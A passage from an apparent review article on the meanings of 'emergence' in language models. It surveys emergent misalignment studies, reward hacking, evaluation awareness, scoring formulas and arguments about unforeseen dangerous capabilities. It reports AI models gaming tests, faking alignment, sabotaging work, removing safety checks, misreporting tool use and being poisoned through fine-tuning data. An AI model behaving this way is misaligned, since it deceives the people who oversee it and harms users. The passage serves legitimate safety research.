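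New combinations are easiest to test when researchers create the data themselves, as Chan and colleagues did, because they then know exactly what the model has never seen. With web text, they would have to choose a combination, remove every document that contains it while keeping documents that contain its parts separately, and train a model on the rest. If the model still had the ability, they would know that it could put the ability together from the parts. If it didn't, they would have to repeat the experiment with a larger model, since the larger of the two models Briakou and colleagues trained kept most of an ability that the smaller one lost.

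## Unwanted behaviours that are called emergent

Researchers in AI safety use the word "emergent" for behaviour that developers don't want, such as malicious advice or sabotage, unlike the Bengali translation that Google was proud of. They mostly mean that the model was not trained to behave this way. Readers who know the word from graphs of model size can easily misunderstand it.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

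The best-known case comes from *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 ordinary requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained security flaws and did not mention them. When the researchers then asked the model about other subjects, some of its answers recommended crimes, praised dictators or argued that AI should enslave humans. They called these answers misaligned, meaning that they conflict with human values.

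A second model gave every answer separate scores from 0 to 100 for alignment and coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, which excluded gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions, but only 6% on 48 questions that the team had registered in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) adds that the team chose the eight afterwards because they showed interesting behaviour. The 6% figure is therefore the better guide to how far the behaviour spread. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in 2026, reports misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases.

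Two controls narrow down the cause. Fine-tuning on secure code did not make models misaligned. Fine-tuning on the same flawed code mostly did not either when the user in the examples had asked for it for a security course. The misalignment therefore depended not only on the flaws but also on what they implied about the intentions of the code's author.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found the same effect outside code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o separately on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, and each version became broadly misaligned. When asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

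"Emergent" here means that narrow training produced broad behaviour that nobody intended. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that a survey of experts before publication showed the result to be highly unexpected. This kind of surprise differs from a failed forecast based on smaller models.

### Small models and large ones

Turner and colleagues produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 500 million parameters by fine-tuning them on bad medical, financial or sporting advice. A 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent answers 99% of the time. So "emergent" here does not mean that the behaviour is absent in small models.

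Schreiber and Goldstein's results complicate this. They reproduced the effect of insecure code in GPT-4o, then tested 12 open models with 4 to 671 billion parameters, comparing copies trained on insecure code with copies trained on secure code. Only two of the open models became more misaligned with both random seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so with one seed. Across all 13 models, the effect increased with model size, with a correlation of 0.67, but this depended mainly on the largest models and on an outside estimate of GPT-4o's size.

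The size at which the behaviour appears depends on the training data and on how closely that data resembles the test, which included questions about harm and safety. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 became misaligned on the same test. Someone who looked only at the results for insecure code might call the effect emergent by the 2022 definition as well. The models also came from four families, so differences in their earlier training could explain part of the correlation.

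### A sudden change during fine-tuning

Some researchers have instead looked for sharp changes as the number of fine-tuning steps increases. Turner and colleagues reported a sudden transition in both their models' behaviour and the parameters they were adjusting. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V3.1 showed no extra misalignment for the first eight of 40 steps, then quickly became much more misaligned. By step eight it had already gained 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code, so a developer who stopped there would have had nearly all the intended skill without the side effect. With medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, and stopping before it did always meant losing more than a tenth of the skill.

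The internal signs of a transition have proved less reliable. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on harmful financial advice, then on sound advice, then on harmful advice again. They tracked whether the adjusted parameters suddenly changed direction. Their measure of this spiked at about step 200 of the first phase, but the spike did not coincide with a rise in misaligned answers and did not recur in the later phases.

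At first, 40 examples of sound advice seemed to correct the model's misalignment, and further harmful advice had little effect. Rao and colleagues then noticed that the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. After they made the lengths similar, the model could become misaligned again.

The scoring rule can also exaggerate a change. If all answers slip from 35 to 25 on the alignment scale, they cross the cutoff of 30 and the misalignment rate goes from 0 to 100%. Nadaf found that the model he used as a judge gave only about ten different scores, so the measured rate depended largely on how often it gave one particular score. Schaeffer and colleagues raised the same objection to exact match.

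Researchers sometimes carry over the idea of a sudden change from emergent abilities to unwanted behaviours without checking that it applies. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2026) gives emergent abilities and emergent misalignment as examples of changes that "manifest abruptly". It then describes emergent misalignment as an unexpected onset of undesirable behaviour, which could just as well be gradual.

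### A villain the model already knew

Researchers have had more success in finding a mechanism. According to Wang and colleagues, Soligo and others found a direction in a model's activations that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. Adding this direction to an aligned model's activations made the model misaligned, and removing it from several misaligned models that had been trained in different ways made them more aligned.

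Wang and colleagues looked for such directions in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into many features, few of which are active at once. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning and tested the features whose activity had increased most. They named the strongest one the "toxic persona". In ordinary training text, it responds mainly to the words of morally questionable characters. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and suppressing it in the fine-tuned models reduced such answers.

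One suggested explanation is that the model learns to imitate many characters during pre-training, including villains. A villain is more likely to write flawed code without disclosing the flaws, so imitating one lowers the loss on the fine-tuning examples. The model would then also express a villain's views on unrelated subjects, such as dictators.

A small calculation shows why a few thousand examples could be plenty. Suppose a model starts with a 1% probability that the author it is imitating is malicious. A malicious author hides a flaw in half of all programs, and an honest one makes the same mistake in 1%. After one flawed program, the probability of malice is 34%, and after two it is 96%. If the user asked for flawed code for a course, both authors would supply it, so the examples would not be evidence of malice. Fine-tuning doesn't literally calculate these odds, but the illustration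 fits both the main result and the control.

Nadaf tested whether the relevant structure exists before fine-tuning. He recorded how the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model differed depending on whether a prompt described the speaker of the same text as reckless or cautious. The sets of directions he found for four unrelated topics largely overlapped. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning on harmful data reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the directions he had found to the model without fine-tuning produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

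These effects are large, but they come from one model and one researcher, and blocking the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour. The security-course control also failed in Nadaf's own runs on code. Models trained on the innocently framed code gave misaligned answers about as often as the others or more often (4.5–8.0% of the time, compared with 1.8–5.2%).

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that fine-tuning erodes the model's earlier safety training. Schreiber and Goldstein found some support for this, since models that started out better aligned deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues got just as much misalignment from a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, so erosion of safety training can hardly be the whole explanation.

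A persona that predicts and controls answers on many subjects may be emergent in the new-mechanism sense, since it is a candidate for the kind of coarse variable that Krakauer and colleagues require. This description is incomplete, because different features produce different kinds of bad behaviour. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) traced the contributions of individual attention heads and found that three of the five most important locations were the same in every fine-tuned model. But if Nadaf is right that fine-tuning uses an organisation that was already there, the mechanism may have emerged during pre-training, before the misalignment appeared.

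The same features make the behaviour somewhat predictable. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona was already more active when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although they saw no misaligned answers until the share was between 25% and 75%. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on particular questions afterwards. Researchers developed both methods after they knew about the effect, so neither would have helped the experts in the survey predict it.

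### Do stories about villains count as training?

The insecure programs contained no praise of dictators, but the pre-training text surely included characters who praised them. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues tried to find out what such text contributes in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). They identified features that cause misalignment in four open models and searched a million web documents for those that activated the features most. They found fictional villains, accounts of domination and abuse, and a lot of sarcastic opinion writing.

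They then fine-tuned models on the documents themselves, and on new questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, had written using the documents as a starting point. These are the highest rates for Gemma 3, a 27-billion-parameter Google model, with the original kind of harmful advice for comparison:

| Fine-tuning data | Misaligned answers | Incoherent answers |
|---|---|---|
| Subtly harmful medical advice | 35.0% | 5.4% |
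| Web documents, tidied up and presented as answers | 4.6% | 32.1% |
| Answers written by a model from the same documents | 10.4% | 9.6% |

The human-written documents mostly made the model incoherent. The model-written answers had a clearer effect, more than twice as strong as that of answers based on randomly chosen documents (4.0%). So the subject matter contributed to the effect, but so did either the question-and-answer format or some property of model-written text. Vetter and colleagues couldn't tell which.

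The researchers suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character learned in pre-training to the role of assistant. On this account, the model learns the character from stories about villains, and learns from the insecure code when to play it. It would then produce behaviour that neither source shows in full, much as a model might combine known skills in a new way. However, the companies have not published their training data, so the researchers searched a substitute. They also could not afford to retrain a model without such stories.

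The experiments also leave it unclear how often this would happen by accident. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on flawed code and bad answers written by people, and found less than 1% misalignment unless the model had also become noticeably incoherent.

### Rewards for cheating

A more realistic route to misalignment is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward in a way the designers did not want. For example, a model told to repair a program may instead alter the tests that check it. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied this in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They gave a pre-trained model information about such tricks, through specially written documents or prompts, and then used reinforcement learning to train it on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training.

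The model learned to cheat, as expected. It also began to cooperate with malicious users, to reason about harmful goals, to pretend to be better aligned than it was, and to attempt sabotage when it worked as a coding agent. Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chat-like tests, but it still misbehaved in tasks where it acted on its own.

Preventing the cheating worked, as did more varied safety training and "inoculation prompting", in which the prompt during training presents the cheating as acceptable. With inoculation prompting, the model still learned to cheat, but the misbehaviour no longer spread to other situations.

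A later replication, *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), supports the main result. Misalignment rose when models began to cheat and did not rise in runs where they never learned to. Inoculated models cheated but scored about the same as models that had never cheated. *Shallow Beliefs* also used documents to teach a model beforehand that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour. The model affirmed this even under hostile questioning, but it still became misaligned when it learned to cheat.

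The unwanted behaviour can take different forms. Wang and colleagues studied a model in OpenAI's o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80% of programming tasks. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment, yet it more often claimed results from tools it could not use and more often removed safety checks that slowed down its work. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that models with about the same overall rate of misalignment can differ greatly in which behaviours have changed.

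Rewarding a model for cheating trains it to cheat, whatever the designers intended, but the reward alone was not enough to produce wider misbehaviour such as sabotage. The inoculated models also earned rewards for cheating and did not go on to behave badly elsewhere. As with the security course, the context changed what the examples implied about the character behind them. The model did not have to invent the cheating, because MacDiarmid and colleagues deliberately supplied descriptions of the tricks in its data, but those descriptions don't account for the sabotage.

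### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Researchers can sometimes see this in the model's written reasoning. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, studied it with OpenAI in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). In one experimental OpenAI training run, the measured rate of evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

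This is a tenfold increase, but two figures cannot show whether it was sudden, and a single run is weak evidence about whether larger models are more prone to it. "Emergent" fits best in the sense that nobody set out to teach the model to spot tests. Training may still have encouraged this behaviour. Possible reasons are that the web contains many descriptions of AI tests and that a model may earn more reward if it works out what a grader is checking.

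Evaluation awareness can make other results misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises a fifth of the tests, the measured rate will be 8%, and if it recognises all of them, the rate will be zero. The model's written reasoning may not reveal every case, since a model could recognise a test without mentioning it.

Unplanned behaviour can involve several models at once. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported that agents OpenAI was testing in July had coordinated in ways nobody had set up. Here too, the training text may have supplied relevant examples, since it contains many descriptions of people working together.

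### Why the developer's intentions matter

A developer's ignorance matters for safety because people design tests and safeguards around the behaviour they expect, even if, as Rogers and Luccioni object, it may tell us little about the model. A company that fine-tunes a model to give car advice will probably check the model's car advice. If some of the training answers were wrong, the model may also give bad answers on unrelated subjects, such as robbing banks, and the company may never find out.

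If the training data or rewards did teach the behaviour, the developer can try to remove the cause, but has to recognise it first. For some of the features that Vetter and colleagues studied, no single topic accounted for more than a tenth of the documents that activated them most, so a filter for violent stories would miss sarcastic blog posts. Rewards are easier to change if someone notices the model cheating.

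If the behaviour arose from a new combination of harmless parts, the developer would find no examples of it in the data. They would have to test the model on subjects far from its training, watch for changes in features such as the toxic persona, or stop fine-tuning early. These precautions also help when the cause is in the data but nobody has found it.

A behaviour that a model's developer did not intend may still have been intended by someone else. Wang and colleagues warn that an attacker could plant harmless-looking but incorrect examples in a company's fine-tuning data to make its model misaligned. The company would be as unprepared to guard against the misalignment as if it had happened by accident, because the company neither intended it nor knew about it.

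Emergent misalignment can be easy to reverse once someone has found it. Wang and colleagues realigned a model they had trained on insecure code with fewer than 200 examples of secure code. But to find the misalignment, they had to ask the model about something other than programming.

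## Tests for emergence, and cases on which the meanings disagree

Two researchers with the same scores can disagree about whether an ability is emergent because they apply different tests. Most published tests measure sharpness, even when researchers use them to draw conclusions about something else.

### Near chance, then well above it

Under the most widely used test, which comes from Wei and colleagues, an ability is emergent if scores stay near random up to some scale and then rise well above random. *Agentic Large Language Models* (October 2026) still gives this test in almost the same words.

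Deciding what counts as near random takes judgement. Wei and colleagues sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, mainly into emergent, smoothly improving and flat. They conceded that the definition was "potentially subjective", but thought any numerical cutoff would just turn the same judgement into a rule. Two of them made sure they agreed on every task they called emergent. Forty tasks fitted none of the groups, some because they had too few questions to give a clear result.

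One task they called emergent, about logical arguments, has only 32 questions. If each had four options, a model would need 13 right answers (41%) before the probability of doing so well by guessing fell below 5%. On MMLU, which has 14,042 questions, a score of 26% is enough to meet that threshold. A score of 38% can therefore be near chance on the first test, while 26% is measurably above chance on MMLU, though few people would call 26% "well above" chance.

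Word in Context is a borderline case between chance and above-chance performance. With several examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored about 55% on the development questions, where guessing would score 50%. The advantage disappeared on the official test questions, and Wei and colleagues counted the result as chance.

The printed definition needs only two models, a smaller one without the ability and a larger one with it. But showing a flat stretch followed by a rise needs at least three scores. With PaLM's three sizes, the flat stretch consists of two scores. When only the largest model beats chance, as in the Gopher family on TruthfulQA, the rise depends on a single training run, which may have been lucky.

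A flat average score can also hide opposing changes on different questions. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, grouped test questions by difficulty. As models grew, scores on hard questions fell and later rose, while scores on easy questions rose, fell and then rose steadily. At first the two trends cancelled out. For example, if a four-option test is half easy and half hard, a model that gets 32% of the easy questions and 18% of the hard ones averages 25%, the same as guessing. Wu and Lo use the separate trends to predict where the average will start rising sharply and how it will continue.

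Whether an ability counts as absent also depends on how the model is prompted. On three-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 got 1.4% right with no worked example and 15.4% with one, so a tester could call the ability absent or present at that size. Zhao and colleagues point out that MMLU tests both knowledge and the ability to answer in the required format, and they attribute the sudden rises in MMLU scores to the format. A small model might have learned the capital of Australia and still fail to reply with a single letter. Kearns cites studies in which paraphrasing questions, or changing the names in arithmetic problems, drastically altered scores.

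Further training can have the same effect as a better prompt. Wei and colleagues report that Tay and colleagues took a trained model and briefly trained it further on a different objective, which was to restore damaged text. The model could then do several BIG-Bench tasks that had seemed to need a larger model. Testers can show that a model has an ability by finding one method that works, but to show that it lacks the ability they have to list the prompts and fine-tuning they tried, and someone may still find another method that works.

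### Breakthroughness and linearity

The BIG-Bench team wrote two formulas to replace judgement by eye. They use a family's scores in order of model size, and a "step" is the difference between one score and the next:

breakthroughness = I / √(median of the squared steps)

linearity = I / √(mean of the squared steps)

Here *I* is the highest score minus the lowest, made negative if the highest comes before the lowest. The emergence score that Schaeffer and colleagues used in 2023 is the same measure as breakthroughness.

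For the scores 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.80, the steps are 0, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.76. The median of their squares is 0.0001, and its square root is 0.01. Dividing the range, 0.78, by this root gives a breakthroughness of 78. For the scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, every step is 0.2 and the range is 0.8, so breakthroughness is 4. A single huge step has a large effect on the mean of the squares but little on the median, so the two formulas can distinguish a jump from an even rise.

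The results change when a developer adds models, even if the new scores fit the old curve:

| Scores, from smallest model to largest | Breakthroughness | Linearity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.80 | 78 | 2.1 |
| The same, with a model at 0.40 before the last | 78 | 3.2 |
| The same, with models at 0.30 and 0.55 before the last | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 4 | 4 |
| The same, with four larger models at 0.9 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
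| The same, with five larger models at 0.9 | Undefined | 6 |

Adding one model halfway up the jump leaves breakthroughness at 78, and adding a second lowers it to 4.4, because half of the steps are then large. In the last row, more than half of the steps are zero, so the formula divides by zero. These flat steps are at the top of the curve, where the models have stopped improving, but the formula does not distinguish them from flat steps at chance. The problem with linearity is that its range depends on the number of models. On a curve that never falls, it lies between √n and n, where n is the number of steps, so a value of 4 is the maximum for five models but well below the maximum of 9 for ten.

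The formulas use model size only to order the scores, so the 13-fold gap between GPT-3's two largest versions counts the same as a twofold gap would. The size of the rise doesn't matter either, since scores that climb from 0.2% to 8% have the same breakthroughness as scores ten times as high.

GPT-3's three-digit addition scores have a breakthroughness of about 321 with fifty worked examples and 683 with none, although the models did far worse without examples. The higher figure depends on a median step of only 0.05 percentage points, or one problem out of 2,000. It would have fallen to 342 if the 1.3-billion-parameter model had solved one more problem, and would have been undefined if the 760-million-parameter model had done so instead.

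Schaeffer and colleagues write that the score "only suggests emergence", and they checked their conclusions against Wei's hand-made list. Zhao and colleagues showed with small networks that the score also varies with the random seed.

The formulas are still useful for sorting many tasks quickly. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) compared 12 BIG-Bench tasks that improve evenly with six that show a breakthrough, and plotted accuracy against perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose sharply once perplexity fell below 8, a loss of about 2.1. The rise came from a growing gap between the probabilities of the right and wrong options.

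### A regression test for code models

Judging a curve by eye is especially hard when a model family has only a few models. O'Brien, Rodriguez-Cardenas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Emergent Capabilities of LLMs for Software Engineering*, therefore proposed a test based on regression. The user chooses a task, a model family, a metric, a regression method and a threshold. In their own study, they fitted a straight line to the scores against the number of parameters, and would call the ability emergent if the average distance between the scores and the line was more than 0.10. They chose this threshold in advance because it roughly separated smooth curves from emergent ones in synthetic data.

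They tested CodeGen, a family of code-writing models with 350 million, 2.7 billion, 6.1 billion and 16.1 billion parameters, on fixing bugs, translating programs and writing notes describing code changes. They found no evidence of emergence.

This test could easily miss a sudden jump. If the four models scored 0, 0, 0 and 0.80, the average distance from the line would be 0.096, so the jump would count as ordinary growth. If scores instead rose smoothly from 0 to 1 in proportion to the logarithm of model size, as 0, 0.53, 0.75 and 1, the distance would be 0.172 and the curve would count as emergent. O'Brien and colleagues also use a root-mean-square error, but their printed formula divides by the number of models outside the square root. For scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1, the formula gives only 0.074, so even that jump would count as ordinary growth.

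O'Brien and colleagues use distance from the line as a proxy for unpredictability, but they fit the line to all four scores, including the one a forecaster would have to predict. To test a real forecast, they would need to fit the line to the three smaller models and measure its error on the fourth. For the logarithmic series, such a line predicts a score of 2.06 when the maximum is 1, so the error would reflect the choice of a straight line more than the models' behavior.

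They also count BLEU, the metric based on shared words and phrases, as continuous. Schaeffer and colleagues disagree. BLEU multiplies the shares of matching runs of one, two, three and four words, so a perfect three-word answer can score zero because it contains no run of four. Smoothed versions, which O'Brien and colleagues used for some of their scores, avoid these zeros. This problem with BLEU also weakens a 2022 check in which Wei and colleagues rescored three tasks with metrics including BLEU, found that the jumps remained, and concluded that exact match could not be the whole explanation.

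### Measures of causal emergence

Researchers who study complex systems have tried to measure whether a coarse description of a system gives more information about what it will do than a detailed one, which is close to the new-mechanism sense of emergence. *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reviews these measures. One of the two main ones, from Erik Hoel and others, applies to systems that move between states with fixed probabilities. It uses effective information, which is how much the present state reveals about the next one if an experimenter sets the present state at random, with all states equally likely. A system shows causal emergence if grouping its states raises its effective information.

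Suppose a system has four states. From A, B or C it moves to A, B or C with equal probability, and from D it always returns to D. Its effective information is 0.81 bits. If we group A, B and C into one state, X, then X always leads to X and D always leads to D, so the effective information is 1 bit. The coarse description has 0.19 bits more because it leaves out the random movement among A, B and C.

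*Causal emergence is widespread across measures of causation* (2022) reports gains of this kind with every measure it compared, in systems that are noisy at the detailed level. The one exception is average effective information with states weighted by how often they actually occur. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had raised this as a possible objection to the theory. In the example, choosing among four states at random puts the system in D a quarter of the time, and choosing between two puts it there half the time. That difference accounts for the entire gain of 0.19 bits. The 2022 paper replies that, with observed frequencies, effective information becomes mutual information, which researchers do not traditionally use as a measure of causation.

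Hoel's measure requires all the transition probabilities and a way of grouping the states. A researcher can search for the grouping with the highest effective information, but this is impractical for large systems. Fernando Rosas and others proposed an alternative that needs no grouping. *Greater than the parts* (Mediano, Rosas and colleagues, 2021) explains that this alternative is based on information about a system's future that its parts do not give separately. For example, two switches might either both flip or both stay as they are at each step, with equal probability. The position of one switch doesn't help predict what comes next, but the two positions together show whether the switches will match, because they either always match or never do.

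Yuan and colleagues note that, in practice, the usual method of calculation still needs someone to specify a coarse variable, such as whether the switches match. The method also gives only a sufficient condition for emergence, so a negative result does not rule it out. Rajpal and Goodman encountered the same difficulty with their network of 500 units.

To use either measure on a language model, a researcher has to decide what counts as a state and a time step. The state could be all the activations in one layer, and the time step the move to the next layer. There are far too many possible activations to list, and because a network computes the same ones every time from the same input, the researcher also has to decide where any randomness comes from. *Quantifying Semantic Emergence in Language Models* (2024) proposes a measure specifically for language models. Neither Hoel's measure nor Rosas's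 includes model size, so anyone who claims that a mechanism emerged with scale would have to repeat the measurement on models of different sizes.

### The tests compared

The table adds some tests that rely on loss, forecasts, the network's internals or the training data:

| Test | Input | Meaning it measures | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near chance, then well above | Scores of at least three models from one family | Sharpness | A new prompt or a longer test can reverse the verdict |
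| Breakthroughness (the emergence score) | Scores in order of model size | Sharpness | Undefined when most steps are zero, and one answer can halve it |
| Linearity | Scores in order of model size | Evenness, the opposite of sharpness | Values depend on the number of models |
| Regression on model size | Scores and parameter counts | Distance from a straight line | Misses a jump from 0 to 80% and picks out a smooth logarithmic rise |
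| Loss threshold (Du and colleagues) | Scores and pre-training loss | Sharpness, along the loss axis | After a change of data, models with equal loss can differ greatly in ability |
| Several tasks improving as the model learns a structure (Lubana and colleagues) | Scores on several tasks, and known structure in the data | Sharpness, with some evidence of a new mechanism | The structure and the scores may only be correlated |
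| Forecast of a hidden result | Smaller models' results, a method and a margin of error | Unpredictability | A miss counts only against that method |
| Effective information | Transition probabilities and a grouping of states | New mechanism | The gain can come from the weighting of states |
| Information decomposition | Behaviour of the parts over time, and usually a coarse variable | New mechanism | A negative result settles nothing |
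| Coarse variables that explain the behaviour (Krakauer and colleagues) | Access to the network's internals | New mechanism | Someone has to find the variables first |
| Removing relevant training data | The data, and a new training run | Untrained-for | Filters remove too much or too little |

The failure listed for the loss threshold comes from *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, which gives it as a reason to look for mechanisms.

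### Four constructed cases

Real abilities often fit more than one meaning of emergence, which makes it hard to see what depends on which meaning. An invented case can fit one meaning but not another.

Suppose an exam has 1,000 yes-or-no questions, drawn at random from a large pool, and a pass mark of 62%. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds four percentage points to a model's accuracy, so five successive models answer 52%, 56%, 60%, 64% and 68% of the questions correctly. They pass 0%, 0%, 10%, 91% and 100% of such exams. A developer who has trained only the first three models can extend the line for accuracy and calculate the last two pass rates to the nearest percent. The pass rate rises sharply, but the rise is predictable and can be explained without a new mechanism.

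In the next case, forecasters miss a smooth rise. Three models score 20%, 22% and 24% on a test where random guessing scores zero. Forecasters all predict 26%, 28% and 30% for the next three larger models, which instead score 29%, 37% and 48%. The last forecast is 18 points too low, so the result was unpredictable by the method the forecasters used. But the curve never jumps. Its largest step is 11 points, and its breakthroughness is 5.6, close to the 5 that a perfectly even rise would give.

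A larger network can use a new algorithm without scoring any better than a smaller one. Suppose a small network has memorised the sums of all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, while a larger one adds the units, carries and adds the tens. Both get every sum right with almost complete confidence, so accuracy and loss don't distinguish them. A researcher could find the difference by altering the activations that represent the carry, or by testing the networks on three-digit numbers. Zhao and colleagues' one-layer networks are a real example, because their scores at the trained lengths did not reveal that they would fail at longer ones.

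The last case is a skill that a developer trains for without being able to predict reliably the model size at which it will first appear. Models of five sizes are trained to reverse long strings of letters. From smallest to largest, their chances of learning to do it are 5%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 95%, depending on the random seed. With one run per size, the first success comes at the third size 38% of the time, at the fourth 30% and at the second 19%. A forecaster who knows all five probabilities and picks the most likely size will be wrong more often than not. The developer supplied the examples and rewarded success, so the skill is not emergent in the untrained-for sense, even though its arrival is hard to predict.

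### Which inferences hold

The cases rule out several inferences that writers on emergence commonly make. Two others are valid, but they are narrow, and three more provide evidence without proof:

| From | To | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stayed at chance and then rose steeply | A line through the flat scores missed the rise | Valid |
| A line through the smaller models' scores predicted the larger ones' | The scores did not jump between the sizes tested | Valid |
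| The rise was steep | Nobody could have forecast it | Fails, as with the exam |
| The rise was smooth | Somebody could have forecast it | Fails, as with the missed scores of 37% and 48% |
| The network has a new mechanism | Its scores changed | Fails, as with two-digit sums |
| Nobody could date the ability | Nobody trained for it | Fails, as with reversing strings |
| Nobody trained for the ability | Nobody could have forecast it | Weak evidence |
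| The rise was steep | The network has a new mechanism | Evidence that depends on the metric |
| The network has a new mechanism | Extrapolation from smaller models may fail | Evidence |

The first row is the part of the 2022 paper's reasoning that works, but it applies only to forecasters who extrapolate the scores themselves.

Developers tend to test the abilities they trained for, so other abilities are more likely to surprise them, mainly because they were not looking for them. But an ability can be predictable even if a model was not specifically trained for it. GPT-3's scores on TriviaQA, for example, improved smoothly and predictably as the model got larger.

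A steep rise is stronger evidence of a new mechanism when steep rises are rare without one. Suppose that a fifth of the abilities under study rest on a new mechanism, and that half of these rise steeply. If 30% of the others also rise steeply under exact match, a steep rise increases the probability of a new mechanism only from 20% to 29%. If only 5% of the others rise steeply under a good partial-credit metric, a steep rise under that metric increases the probability to 71%. Nobody knows the true figures, but a jump is clearly better evidence when it remains after a change of metric.

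A new mechanism is a reason to distrust extrapolation because a fitted curve describes how one way of doing a task improves with scale. If small models recall sums from memory, their scores on sums they have not seen depend on how many similar ones they have stored. Those scores are weak evidence of how a larger model that carries digits will perform. The old trend may still happen to continue after the mechanism changes, as it did for the two-digit sums. A change of mechanism is also hard to predict, because a forecaster who has examined only the small models will find recall in all of them and has to judge from other evidence whether a larger one will learn to carry.

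## The argument from emergence to unforeseen dangerous capabilities

If developers cannot tell from small models what a larger one will do, one of the surprises could be dangerous. A model might turn out to be able to break into computer networks, for example, or to help someone make a biological weapon. The usual argument for this worry runs roughly as follows:

1. Large models have abilities that small models lack.
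2. These abilities appear suddenly and unpredictably.
3. Dangerous capabilities are abilities of this kind.
4. So a dangerous capability may appear in the next model without warning.
5. So developers and governments should take precautions before anyone trains or releases that model.

The word "emergent" makes the first three premises look like one. Premise 1 is the 2022 definition, premise 2 adds sharpness and unpredictability, and premise 3 extends these claims to abilities that the well-known graphs don't cover. The argument is about what models can do, unlike emergent misalignment, which is about how they tend to behave.

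### Four versions of the argument

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic made an early version of this argument in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). They argued that developers can predict a large model's loss but not its specific abilities, much as seasonal averages are easier to predict than daily weather. They gave three examples of abrupt change. The first was GPT-3's three-digit addition, and the second was the performance of DeepMind's Gopher on the MMLU exam questions, where every version below 6 billion parameters scored under 30% and the 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. The third was a series of Google models that write programs, whose success rate rose from 6% to 13% between 68 and 138 billion parameters. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that these are "relatively anodyne capabilities", but add that harmful ones may also emerge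 at scale and "may be difficult to anticipate".

The three examples are steep rises, but the conclusion is about forecasting, so the meaning of "emergence" has changed from sharpness to unpredictability. None of the examples includes a failed forecast. Still, the conclusion is only that harmful abilities *may* behave this way, and a few harmless examples are enough to make that worth investigating.

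Ganguli and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on steep curves. People can ask a language model anything, so its developer may not learn of an ability until somebody asks for it. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, and players found ways to get it to discuss any topic, which GPT-3 had been able to do all along. Ganguli and colleagues also asked language models to predict which defendants in a Florida county would reoffend, a use they oppose. They present this as a case of harmful abilities that "emerge quietly", and in the next sentence they call it "abrupt emergence". But an ability that nobody has asked about could equally have grown gradually.

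Wei and colleagues give a different argument for emergent risks. They write that few-shot abilities appeared without developers explicitly including them in pre-training, and that risks could appear in the same way. Here "emergent" means untrained-for, although they had defined it as absent in smaller models. Their evidence is mostly about how risks change with model size, and some grow while others shrink. Larger models memorised more of their training data, and larger GPT-3 models repeated more human falsehoods, but larger models did better on one test of gender bias. They also count as emergent some risks that "might only exist in future language models" or that nobody has yet described. For these risks, "emergent" means little more than "not yet known". In the same passage, however, they say that risks matter whether or not they fit the definition, and an argument based on that claim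 doesn't need the concept of emergence.

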